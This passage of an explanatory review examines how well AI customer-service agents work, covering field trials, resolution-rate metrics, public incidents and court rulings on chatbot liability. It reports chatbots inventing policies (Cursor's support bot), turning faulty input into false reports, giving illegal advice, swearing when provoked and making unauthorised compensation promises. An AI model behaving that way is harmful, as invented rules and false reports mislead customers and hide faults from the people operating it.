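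The instructions also describe the problem correctly. *Lost in Simulation* gave one participant the order number, the type of keyboard the customer wanted and a second choice in case the shop didn't have it, and told all participants not to make up anything beyond the instructions. A real customer might complain of being charged twice when the second entry is only a temporary hold on the card. Unless the agent worked out that the customer was mistaken, it would refund money the company never took. The telecom tasks come closest to this, since the customer doesn't know what is wrong with the phone, but the simulated phone still reports its settings accurately.

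Role-play can also make an agent look worse than it is. Participants who have just read about an invented order may forget some of the details, whereas customers usually know what they bought and why they want to return it. Such forgetting could explain some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to participants, so the 45.2% success rate with US participants may underestimate the rate for real customers with the same requests.

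## Measurements and surveys from live services

Customers of a live service have real problems and money at stake, unlike paid participants playing a role. But a company usually decides which conversations its AI handles, and it tends to choose the simple ones. If the AI resolves a larger share of its conversations than human representatives do of theirs, that selection alone may explain the difference.

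A field experiment avoids this problem. The company randomly assigns customers or staff to the AI during ordinary business, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

### Suggested replies for human representatives

The best-known study concerns AI that helps human representatives. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 people who gave technical support by chat for a large American seller of business software. The tool, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on support chats, read each conversation and suggested replies, which the representative could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Training places and money were limited, so people on the same team received it at different times, and the researchers used this staggered start in place of random assignment. They estimated the effect with a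 regression:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β AIᵢₜ + γ Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the result of representative i in month t. The term αᵢ accounts for that person's usual result, δₜ for anything that affected everyone that month (such as tax season), and Xᵢₜ for length of service. AIᵢₜ is 1 once the person has the tool and 0 before, εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder, and β is the tool's effect.

Representatives with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour, and those who never received it solved 1.7, but the first group had already solved 2.0 an hour before getting it. With these allowances, the gain is 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%.

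The gain came mostly from speed. The average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter, down from 43 minutes. The share of chats resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction did not change. Less skilled and less experienced staff solved 30% more problems an hour, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Managers chose who received the tool first, so they could have favoured people who were already improving. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this using the date when the first member of each team got the tool, and the estimated gain rose to 0.55 problems an hour.

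A later trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba did assign staff at random, giving some of them a tool that diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). Staff with access replied faster and received better ratings, but their customers came back about the same problem as often as before. The top performers again got worse, this time on both ratings and repeat contacts. When they used the tool, they spent more time away from the chat and replied more slowly.

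In both studies, a person could correct or discard a suggestion before the customer saw it, so the results don't measure how often the AI was wrong.

### An AI interviewer for job applicants

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a voice AI that conducted entire job interviews for a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Of 70,884 applications, those that passed an initial screening were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer that identified itself as an AI at the start, or a choice between the two. The AI and the human interviewers followed the same guide to questions and topics. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and decided whether to make an offer.

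| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered enough required topics, with a natural opening and close | 39% | 42% |
| Applicants who reported gender discrimination in a survey | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants the AI interviewed were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, about 60% of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would conduct lower-quality interviews.

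About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the system had technical problems in 7% of cases. The higher offer rate already accounts for these failures, because the comparison keeps all applicants in their randomly assigned groups. More than half of the AI's interviews fell short of the standard for coverage, and an even larger share of the human interviews did too.

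The revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, puts the sample for the revised main comparison at 53,660 applications and notes that the trial covered one firm, one labour market and one type of job. Google's cloud division helped fund Jabarian, who became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm after the study.

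Interviewing is also a forgiving task for an AI. Applicants want the job, so they have a reason to keep talking when a question is worded oddly. The AI changes no records and makes no promises about money, and a recruiter reviews the whole interview before anyone acts on it.

### AI that answers customers itself

The most informative trial of an AI that deals directly with customers took place on Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups in August 2024. The 302 workers in the AI group supervised a language-model agent that answered customers with standard problems, and handled all other customers themselves. The other 345 handled every chat on their own. The data cover 680,676 chats.

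Standard problems made up only 5.8% of the chats. On these, the AI shortened the average chat by 16.8%. It had no significant effect on how many customers came back about the same problem within seven days, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

On the remaining chats, which people handled in both groups, the workers with AI became slightly faster and their ratings rose by 0.09. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the AI taking over part of the workload, since these workers switched away from their own chats less often. Averaged over all chats, service became 3.2% faster and ratings did not change significantly, but these averages do not show the drop for customers who got the AI.

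A person had to take over about two thirds of the 11,069 chats that the AI began. The researchers compared each kind of outcome with similar chats that a person had handled from the start:

| What happened | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Rating | Customers who came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished the chat alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | No significant change |
| A monitoring program found the problem was beyond the AI | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
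| A monitoring program detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| The supervising worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |

The most surprising result is in the first row: customers rated chats that a company would normally report as successes for the AI 0.86 points lower than similar chats with a person. Weighting each drop by its share of the chats, and counting the second row as zero, gives a total drop of 0.44, close to the measured 0.41. About two thirds of that total comes from chats in which nobody had to intervene.

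Customers served by the AI came back no more often than those served by a person, so Wang and colleagues think they disliked how the AI communicated. The data also fit the explanation that some customers gave up, since they wouldn't come back either and would probably leave a low rating. Only 17% of chats were rated, so the unhappy minority may also be overrepresented in the ratings.

The third row shows that human takeover didn't repair a chat once the customer was frustrated. Workers who took over at that point replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers. Part of the effect may come from the customers, since some who lose patience with an AI would also have lost patience with a person. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, but they couldn't match customers on how angry they would have become. Unlike the overall results,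 the comparisons in this table don't rest on random assignment alone.

*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a randomised trial of AI help for chat staff run by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas. Wang and colleagues report that the AI sped up replies and improved customers' mood in some chats, but did poorly when the company had already failed the customer once.

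The Taobao agent dates from 2024, and current models would probably complete more than 35% of such chats alone. It is harder to predict whether customers would still give low ratings to the completed chats, because the ratings may depend less on the agent's ability than on its manner or on customers' dislike of talking to a machine.

### A fine-tuned model in a support centre

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, built for the researchers' own company. Staff at its support centre answer customers by chat and work through forms for tasks such as credit requests and account checks. One model proposes actions, and a second scores each important one. When the score is too low, the system hands control to a person.

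Their method descends from the GPT-2 experiments. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on logs of what staff had done, written out as one sequence of messages, screen contents and actions. On recorded sessions, the model chose the same type of action as the human representative 79% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general models they tried with written instructions.

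That comparison probably exaggerates the gap because, like tests on recorded dialogues, it penalizes sensible choices that differ from what staff did. When the system suggested actions to staff, 37.2% of their rejections came down to personal preference or optional steps. A model trained on the staff's habits has an advantage on a test that rewards copying them.

The live trials are stronger evidence, because the company assigned customers to groups at random:

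| Comparison | Customers per group | Days | Staff time per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone, then with the AI | about 15,500 | 7 | 227 s → 139 s |
| Older scripted chatbot, then the AI | about 77,000 | 32 | 125 s → 105 s |
| AI with a person approving the end of each session, then without | about 17,000 | 7 | 188 s → 150 s |

The AI cut staff time by 39% compared with staff working alone, and by 16% compared with the company's existing chatbot. The second figure is more relevant to the many companies that already use a chatbot. Staff graded a sample of sessions for correctness without knowing which system had handled each one, and the scores did not differ significantly. Borovkov and colleagues let the AI take only low-risk actions on its own and had a person approve riskier ones, so the trials do not show what would happen if the AI acted alone throughout.

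The AI completed 45% of sessions without staff help, leaving the harder cases to staff. If each customer had one session, the remaining 55% must have taken staff about 253 seconds each to give an average of 139, compared with 227 seconds for the typical session before.

Staff accepted 87% of the AI's suggested clicks on the screen but only 51% of its suggested messages to customers, which were the least dependable part of the system.

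### Selling goods and collecting debts

Sales are easier to measure than support, since the customer either buys or doesn't. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports a trial that an online retailer ran in September and October 2023 with 44,614 shoppers who had asked a question before buying. Two thirds of them got an AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message saying that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, and neither returns nor ratings got worse.

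A large gain is unsurprising because the comparison was with no service at all. The retailer also withheld the conversations from the researchers for confidentiality, so they could not count wrong answers. If the chatbot wrongly told a shopper that a coat was waterproof and the shopper bought it, the sale would count as a success unless the shopper returned the coat.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compares human sales staff with Javo, an open model fine-tuned on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo. From May to September 2026, a trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to Javo, to a general model (GPT-5.2) in the same chat window, to no agent, or, on 20 sites with staffed chat, to a person.

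Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). This figure includes visitors who never opened the chat, so it compares randomly assigned groups. On the staffed sites, 11.26% of people who wrote to Javo made a purchase or booking, compared with 11.20% of those who wrote to staff. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with staff.

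The comparison with staff is weaker than the one with no agent because it includes only visitors who wrote something. Javo greeted visitors once after 25 seconds on a product page, whereas the staff group saw the site's usual chat window. If the greeting attracted buyers who were more eager or less eager than usual, the two groups differ in eagerness as well as in who answered them. Rates of returns, complaints and unsupported product claims stayed within limits that Tannenbaum had set beforehand.

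Choi, Huang and colleagues found in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* that AI callers were substantially less effective than people at getting borrowers to repay late debts. Having people take over the calls after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss further payments.

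People may also respond differently when they know they are talking to a machine. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues, in which a chatbot that did not identify itself sold as well as proficient staff, but disclosing at the start that it was a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Attitudes may have changed since. The AI interviewer in the Philippines always identified itself as AI, and 78% of applicants who had a choice picked it.

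### How a customer who gives up becomes a success

Most companies publish rates rather than experiments, usually under one of three names. Resolution rate is the share of conversations that the company counts as settled without a human representative. Containment is the share that never reach a representative, whether or not anyone solved the problem. Deflection is the share of expected contacts that staff never had to handle, and it can include people who read a help page and left. Companies use these terms inconsistently, so one company may call resolution what another calls containment.

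Suppose 100 customers write to an airline's service agent. Thirty ask for a person and get one. Another 45 leave believing the agent has solved their problem, but eight later find that it hasn't and write again within a week. The other 25 stop replying halfway through, and 12 of those also write again.

| What the airline counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|
| No human representative joined | 70% |
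| No representative joined, and the customer didn't write again within a week | 50% |
| The agent really solved the problem | 37% |

If another 100 people had opened the chat window, read a suggested help page and left, the airline could also claim to have deflected 170 of 200 contacts, or 85%, even though some of those people would never have contacted the airline.

The 13 customers who gave up and never returned count as successes in the first two rows. Counting only customers who confirm that the agent solved their problem would exclude these 13, but it would also exclude many satisfied customers who closed the window without answering.

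For the support-centre system, Borovkov and colleagues count a session as automated if the customer doesn't reply to the AI within a set time. A later message starts a new session. A customer who goes to look for a document and returns after the limit therefore adds one automated session to the total, as does one who leaves in frustration. Their figure for staff time is less affected because it totals all the time spent on a customer, including any second session during the trial.

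Repeat contacts are a better measure than silence, but they need a comparison with human staff. At Taobao, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same problem within a week, although human agents handled nearly all of them. The same figure for a company's AI would look poor unless the company also published the figure for its staff.

A resolution rate depends as much on which chats are counted as on how resolution is defined. The Taobao agent completed 35% of the chats it started, but only 5.8% of chats were suitable for it, so it finished about 2% of the total. A company could truthfully report either 35% or 2% as the system's resolution rate. The total also leaves out customers whose problems an older chatbot had already settled.

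### Klarna and Taobao

Klarna, a Swedish instalment-payment company, published the best-known figures of this kind in February 2024. According to OpenAI's website, Klarna's assistant, which ran on OpenAI's models, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. It did the work of 700 full-time staff and matched them on customer satisfaction. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant's success had changed how the company hired.

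A rough calculation shows that the workload claim is plausible. Working about 160 hours a month each, 700 people have 6.7 million minutes, or just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Customers had previously needed 11 minutes, but chat staff usually deal with several people at once (about three at Taobao), and part of the 11 minutes may have been waiting time.

The quality claims are harder to assess because Klarna compared the assistant with its staff. If a company sends easy questions to an AI and difficult ones to people, the AI's chats should be shorter and lead to fewer repeat inquiries. In the two Alibaba trials, which gave the AI to randomly chosen staff, repeat contacts did not change significantly.

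Klarna later brought people back. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, the Tuck School of Business article that presents the research on Taobao, reports that the company had replaced most of its representatives to save money, found that the AI struggled with complex problems and subtle human exchanges, and reduced its role. The article doesn't say by how much. The reversal is evidence that matching staff on average customer satisfaction was not enough to do without them. It isn't evidence that the figures from the first month were false, because a company can return people to difficult cases while its AI still handles most chats.

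Alibaba instead gave the AI to all its workers on September 1, 2024, the day after its trial ended. This was a much smaller step than Klarna's because the AI handled fewer than one chat in ten, and a designated person supervised each of those chats. The decision makes sense if the company cared about overall speed, which improved, and average ratings, which held steady. Customers who got the AI were less satisfied, but there were too few of them to affect the average.

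Results from live services become outdated quickly. Klarna's announcement and Alibaba's trial both concern models from 2024, and most evidence on newer systems comes from companies testing their own products.

### Failures that go unnoticed

Companies can count only the failures they detect. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied production failures in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The assistant sends reports and answers through messaging apps and relies on about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic check still showed normal operation.

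In one incident, a logging fault stored an error page instead of the day's material. From this, the language model wrote an analysis of a supposed crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest. An ordinary program would probably have sent nothing or an error code. In four of the 22 incidents, the model turned faulty input into a fluent but false report.

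The system had 4,286 automatic tests and 827 further checks, but a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, after 13 hours to 60 days. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the 827 checks had prevented none of them. After Wu added new checks, 87% of the 15 could no longer recur unnoticed.

The study covers one person's system, and Wu classified the incidents with the help of an AI. It also leaves out undiscovered failures. But the problem it describes also affects customer service, perhaps more severely, because Wu read the same assistant's output every day and knew what it should look like, while a customer normally sees one conversation and has nothing to compare it with.

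Complaints are a poor measure of how many calls fail. Answering Service Care, a company that answers calls for other businesses, reports in *Should This Call Be AI or Human?* that after a failed call with an AI, only 5% of consumers complain and 6% give up on the problem. The company benefits from doubts about AI, so its exact figures warrant caution. If the 5% figure is roughly right, 50 complaints would mean about 1,000 failed calls.

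### What customers report in surveys

Surveys reach people who gave up, went elsewhere or never complained. The research firm Gartner (2026), which sells advice to customer service departments, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, including people who buy on behalf of businesses. Half said their interactions are easier when companies use generative AI, and 87% said it is essential that these companies offer a way to reach a person.

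These two answers are compatible, since someone may like the AI for changing a delivery date and want a person for a missing parcel. The 87% figure is a weak guide to what customers would do because the question includes no drawback to the option, such as a longer wait or a higher price. The answer from people who weren't willing to use AI service at all is more revealing. When Gartner asked what might change their minds, the most common reply was the ability to switch to a person if necessary.

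Gartner also found that 58% of customers who use generative AI have had it complete a task, such as booking an appointment or placing an order. The last time they needed customer service, customers were about three times as likely to have used a general assistant such as ChatGPT as the company's own chatbot. If a general assistant gives a customer the wrong refund conditions, the company has no record of the conversation and may first learn of the error when the customer argues with a human representative.

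Gladly, which sells customer service software, commissioned the other large survey, in which Wakefield Research asked 1,000 consumers in the United States about their experiences. Gladly (2026) reports that 88% said a company had resolved their issue through AI, or through AI followed by a person. Only 22% said the experience made them prefer the company.

The 88% is a much broader measure than a resolution rate, because it includes every customer whose problem a person had to step in and solve. By that measure, the Taobao agent could have scored highly even with a person taking over two thirds of its chats. Customers also can't always tell whether a company has settled their problem, as Zhou and colleagues found with their role-players.

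Many customers outside the 22% may have been indifferent, since someone who asked for an address correction and got it has little reason to feel differently about the company. Gladly interprets the gap as a loss of loyalty and blames wasted effort, such as having to repeat information or being unable to reach a person. Its product is meant to solve those problems, and a single survey without a comparison group can't separate the effect of the AI from the annoyance of needing customer service.

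## Incidents and court rulings

Company figures and surveys average over many conversations, while an incident is a single conversation that went wrong and became public because somebody kept a record. An incident shows that a failure is possible and gives some idea of its consequences, but not of how often it happens. A few incidents end in court, where a judge decides whether the company is liable for what its system wrote.

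### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerns two plane tickets. According to the ruling, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the lower price by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

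Air Canada did not accept claims for the reduced fare after the trip. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule, but Moffatt relied on the reply and paid full price for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and a representative estimated the reduced fare at about 380 Canadian dollars each way. There is no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule about late claims.

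Moffatt applied for the refund six days after booking the first flight. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee also pointed out the link and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund but offered a 200-dollar coupon. Moffatt took the claim, without a lawyer, to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

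In February 2024, 15 months after the conversation, tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. By the decision's own figures, the damages should have been $20 higher. Rivers used $1,630.36 as the total for the two full-price tickets, which add up to $1,640.36, and $474.23 as the reduced price of one flight, whose parts add up to $464.23.

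### What kind of system Air Canada used

Many retellings treat the Air Canada case as an example of a language model inventing a rule. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article about chatbot hallucinations, calls the fare policy "fabricated". An executive interviewed in Goldman's *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025) lists Air Canada among the companies whose chatbots hallucinated.

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada doesn't show that a language model made up the chatbot's wrong answer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and he described it only as an automated system that responds to a person's input. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Airlines could already have used generative models by then, but many customer service chatbots sent prewritten replies. A prewritten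 reply with an outdated or badly worded rule would explain the wrong answer equally well.

How to prevent a repeat depends on whether the reply was stored text or generated by a model. If it was stored, everyone who asked the same question probably got the same wrong answer, and an employee could have found the mistake by reading through the chatbot's replies. If a model generated it, the next customer might have got the right answer, and there would be no complete list of replies to check. The case is therefore good evidence about a company's responsibility for its chatbot, but weak evidence about generated text.

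### New York City's business chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York's city government launched a chatbot that answered business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service. According to The City (2024), the government promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

Reporters from The Markup, an investigative newsroom, asked the chatbot questions a landlord might ask, such as whether buildings have to accept tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. The chatbot answered that they don't. According to the investigation, as republished by HackerNoon, New York landlords may not reject tenants because of the source of their income, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The chatbot also told business owners that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and take a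 share of their workers' tips, and it got the minimum wage wrong.

Anyone who followed this advice would have broken the law and harmed tenants or workers, who had never seen the conversation and so would have had no reason to complain about a chatbot.

Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems but kept the chatbot running because he thought it needed real-world use to improve (The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024)). The city added a warning telling users to check answers against the links provided and not to treat them as legal advice. It also improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

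The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and named it as a possible budget cut. It had cost about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of Mamdani's team had brought him the newsroom's articles. By February 4, the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended". This was more than two years after its launch and almost two years after the first reports that it gave illegal advice.

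### Cursor's invented device rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's programming assistant, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. When one of them wrote to customer support, "Sam" replied by email that this was intentional, because Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted in eWeek).

Cursor's AI support bot, Sam, invented a rule limiting how many machines a customer could use. Co-founder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit that there was no such limit. A user's logouts seem to have come from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, that created unwanted sessions on slow connections. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, Truell also said that the company had refunded the user and now labelled AI-written support emails.

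The correction took about three hours (CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*). By then the story had spread among programmers, and several had announced they were cancelling. Goldman also reports cancellations but gives no number, so the cost can't be estimated.

Unlike the Air Canada case, this one clearly involved generated text. It also shows how a false explanation can hide a technical fault, because the customer had reported a real bug and a customer who believed Sam's claim that it was a policy would have stopped reporting it. Wu's personal assistant failed in a similar way when it turned an error page into a report about a crisis.

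The damage was out of proportion to the number of wrong replies because an invented rule, unlike a mistake about one customer's order, seems to apply to everyone who reads about it. Many of the people angry at Cursor had never written to its support address.

### A swearing parcel service and a supermarket assistant with a mother

Reliability also includes how a system behaves towards customers. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked the chatbot of the delivery company DPD about a missing parcel. It couldn't find the parcel, transfer him to a person or give him a phone number (Zeus News, *DPD customer service chatbot swears and calls company 'worst delivery firm'*, 2024). Beauchamp then asked it to tell a joke and write a poem about bad chatbot service, and encouraged it to swear. It did all three, called itself "useless", and called DPD "the worst delivery firm in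 the world", according to Fortune (2024).

The parcel still hadn't arrived when Beauchamp told the story on television. DPD said it had used AI in its chat for years without trouble, but an error occurred after a system update and it immediately switched off the AI part. Cyprus Mail (2024) reports that Beauchamp's post had 1.1 million views within two days.

Beauchamp provoked the swearing, and most customers would never have seen it, but a company would expect a human representative to refuse the same request. τ-bench's database check would have missed the swearing. The chatbot's earlier failure to help got less attention, but it was a more ordinary problem that many other customers may have had. DPD's explanation implies that good results before an update are limited evidence of how the system will behave afterwards.

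In early 2026, customers of Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, reported that its assistant Olive had started talking about its "mother". Olive runs on a language model, but these remarks probably came from prewritten scripts, which a company spokesperson indicated were several years old. According to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), by business professor Uri Gal, an input that looked like a date of birth had probably triggered a stored "fun fact". Woolworths removed the script after customers complained.

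Testers also found wrong prices for basic groceries. Gal suggests that Olive's connection to current price data was weak, but this is an inference from how language models work. Removing the old script would not correct the prices, and the script would have remained even if the language model had been replaced.

### Why incidents don't add up to a failure rate

All these failures became public because someone made an extra effort. Moffatt kept a screenshot, the Cursor user posted the email, Beauchamp shared his chat, and the reporters in New York chose questions on which a wrong answer would matter. A customer who pays a fee that a chatbot wrongly said was due will probably never find out. Plausible errors about rules are therefore likely to be underrepresented among public incidents, compared with errors that are funny or easy to check. A company with no public incidents may have a reliable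 system, few users, or users who didn't notice its errors.

New York is unusual because auditors later examined the same chatbot. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) compares the city's figures with the auditors' own calculations:

| Measure | City's figure | Auditors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% (August 2025) |
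| Negative feedback | about 2.25% | 71.4% (July and August 2025) |

The city divided the number of accurate answers by a count of recorded prompts, while the auditors divided by all the questions that users had asked. The city also left out answers that it had marked as having "room for improvement". The auditors also doubted the underlying report because it contained no inconsistent answers, although they had found some themselves. The true accuracy may therefore have been lower than either figure.

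The two feedback figures come from nearly the same data. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August but left only 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors' method counts only the rated answers, which makes 71.4% of them negative. The city's method treats unrated answers as satisfactory, which lowers the negative share to about 2.3%. Users who leave ratings may be unhappier than the rest, and about 97% of the questions went unrated, so the data can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

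The auditors also repeated questions. The chatbot first said it had no information about rubbish collection for businesses, but gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It failed to help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered when they moved one word. Changing "NYC" to "nyc" could also change the result. The auditors point out that this could particularly affect people with learning disabilities and people whose first language isn't English. City officials replied that generative AI may not always be consistent.

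These trials were too few to give a rate either, but they show that the chatbot's problems had changed by late 2025. The incidents reported in 2024 involved confident, illegal advice. The audit describes many refusals to answer ordinary questions about licences, childcare and even who the mayor was, possibly because the city had restricted the chatbot after the bad publicity.

Incidents also give a poor idea of what failures normally cost. Suppose an airline's service agent wrongly promises refunds to 100 customers a month. If all of them won what Moffatt did, the airline would pay about $81,000 a month. If only 5% took action, it would pay about $4,000. That is the share of people who complain after a failed AI call in Answering Service Care's survey. Customers would bear most of the loss, and the airline would have little financial reason to fix the agent unless a case attracted publicity.

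### Google's summary of a publisher

The most detailed ruling on generated text so far is about a search engine. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a German publisher's online shop and *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word the search box had suggested. AI Overviews, which uses a generative model to summarise search results, generated the answer.

The summary began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It said the company lured people into subscriptions and often changed its name to avoid being identified. It also connected the company with other firms and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), a sworn statement denied any connection with those firms, and none of the pages the summary linked to mentioned one. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business,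 which didn't mention the publisher.

On February 2, lawyers for the publisher and its subsidiary, which the summary also named, demanded that Google stop. Google replied by email that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. A similar summary still appeared on February 10, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later summaries distinguished the shop from the dubious firm.

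Google argued in court that the accusations had some basis, citing complaints on review sites and forums about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and changes of name. The judges answered that a review does not prove that its claims are true, and that these reviews were not reliable evidence of subscription traps or a link to the other firms.

On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. The court rejected parts of the publishers' request, including a ban on saying that they sold subscriptions by dubious means. Google must pay 80% of the court costs. The company announced in June that it would appeal (Xpert.Digital (2026)), and the ruling was not final at that point (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

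### Two cases that the AI companies won

Courts have also ruled for the companies. In a case before the Hangzhou Internet Court in China, a chatbot had given a student incorrect information about a university campus. When the student objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it turned out to be wrong. The student sued on the basis of this promise. The court dismissed the claim, as Cai reports in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (2026).

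In the United States, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrote that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The complaint contained no such accusation, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that Riehl could not reasonably have taken the summary as fact, because he had received warnings and soon found out that it was false. It also held that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

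| Case | Who sued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | A customer who had paid too much | $812.02 for the customer |
| Munich, AI Overviews | Two companies that the summary accused | Ban on repeating most of the claims; Google said it would appeal |
| Hangzhou, campus information | A user to whom the chatbot had promised money | Claim dismissed |
| Walters v. OpenAI | A man whom the summary accused | Claim dismissed |

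Four cases under four legal systems do not amount to a trend, but the judges had to deal with similar arguments.

### Who is speaking

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Many retellings attribute the separate-entity claim to the airline itself. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the information on any other page.

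Google had a better argument, because other people had written the pages its system summarised. German courts treat a search engine that only lists links as an indirect participant, which has to act only once somebody has pointed out an obvious violation. Google wanted the same treatment, and told The Decoder for *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) that the summaries "reflect" information already on the web.

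The Munich judges disagreed, mainly because the system had made claims that none of the linked pages contained. It had also gone beyond showing what others had published by writing its own sentences, arranging them under its own headings and answering the question with "Yes". The judges treated the text as Google's own statement because only Google could influence the algorithms. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but this theory of liability unusual.

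The court treated the text as Google's when assigning blame, but gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because an algorithm's output does not express anybody's conviction. These positions are compatible, since a company can be responsible for a product without holding the opinions it generates.

The Hangzhou court also refused to treat the chatbot as a legal person, but here the finding helped the company. The chatbot couldn't make a commitment of its own and its operator hadn't made one, so the promise of 100,000 yuan wasn't binding. A promise usually binds a company only if someone with authority made it or appeared to, while a false statement can do harm even if nobody intended it.

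A service agent that promises a refund falls between these cases. The company deploys it to tell customers about refunds, so a customer has a much better reason to rely on its promise than the student did. An airline would also find it hard to use Google's defence, because its chatbot describes the airline's own rules and no outside author shares the responsibility. The airline could still argue that an absurd promise, such as a free flight every week for life, should have made the customer suspicious.

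### Whether a warning or a link excuses the error

Air Canada pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

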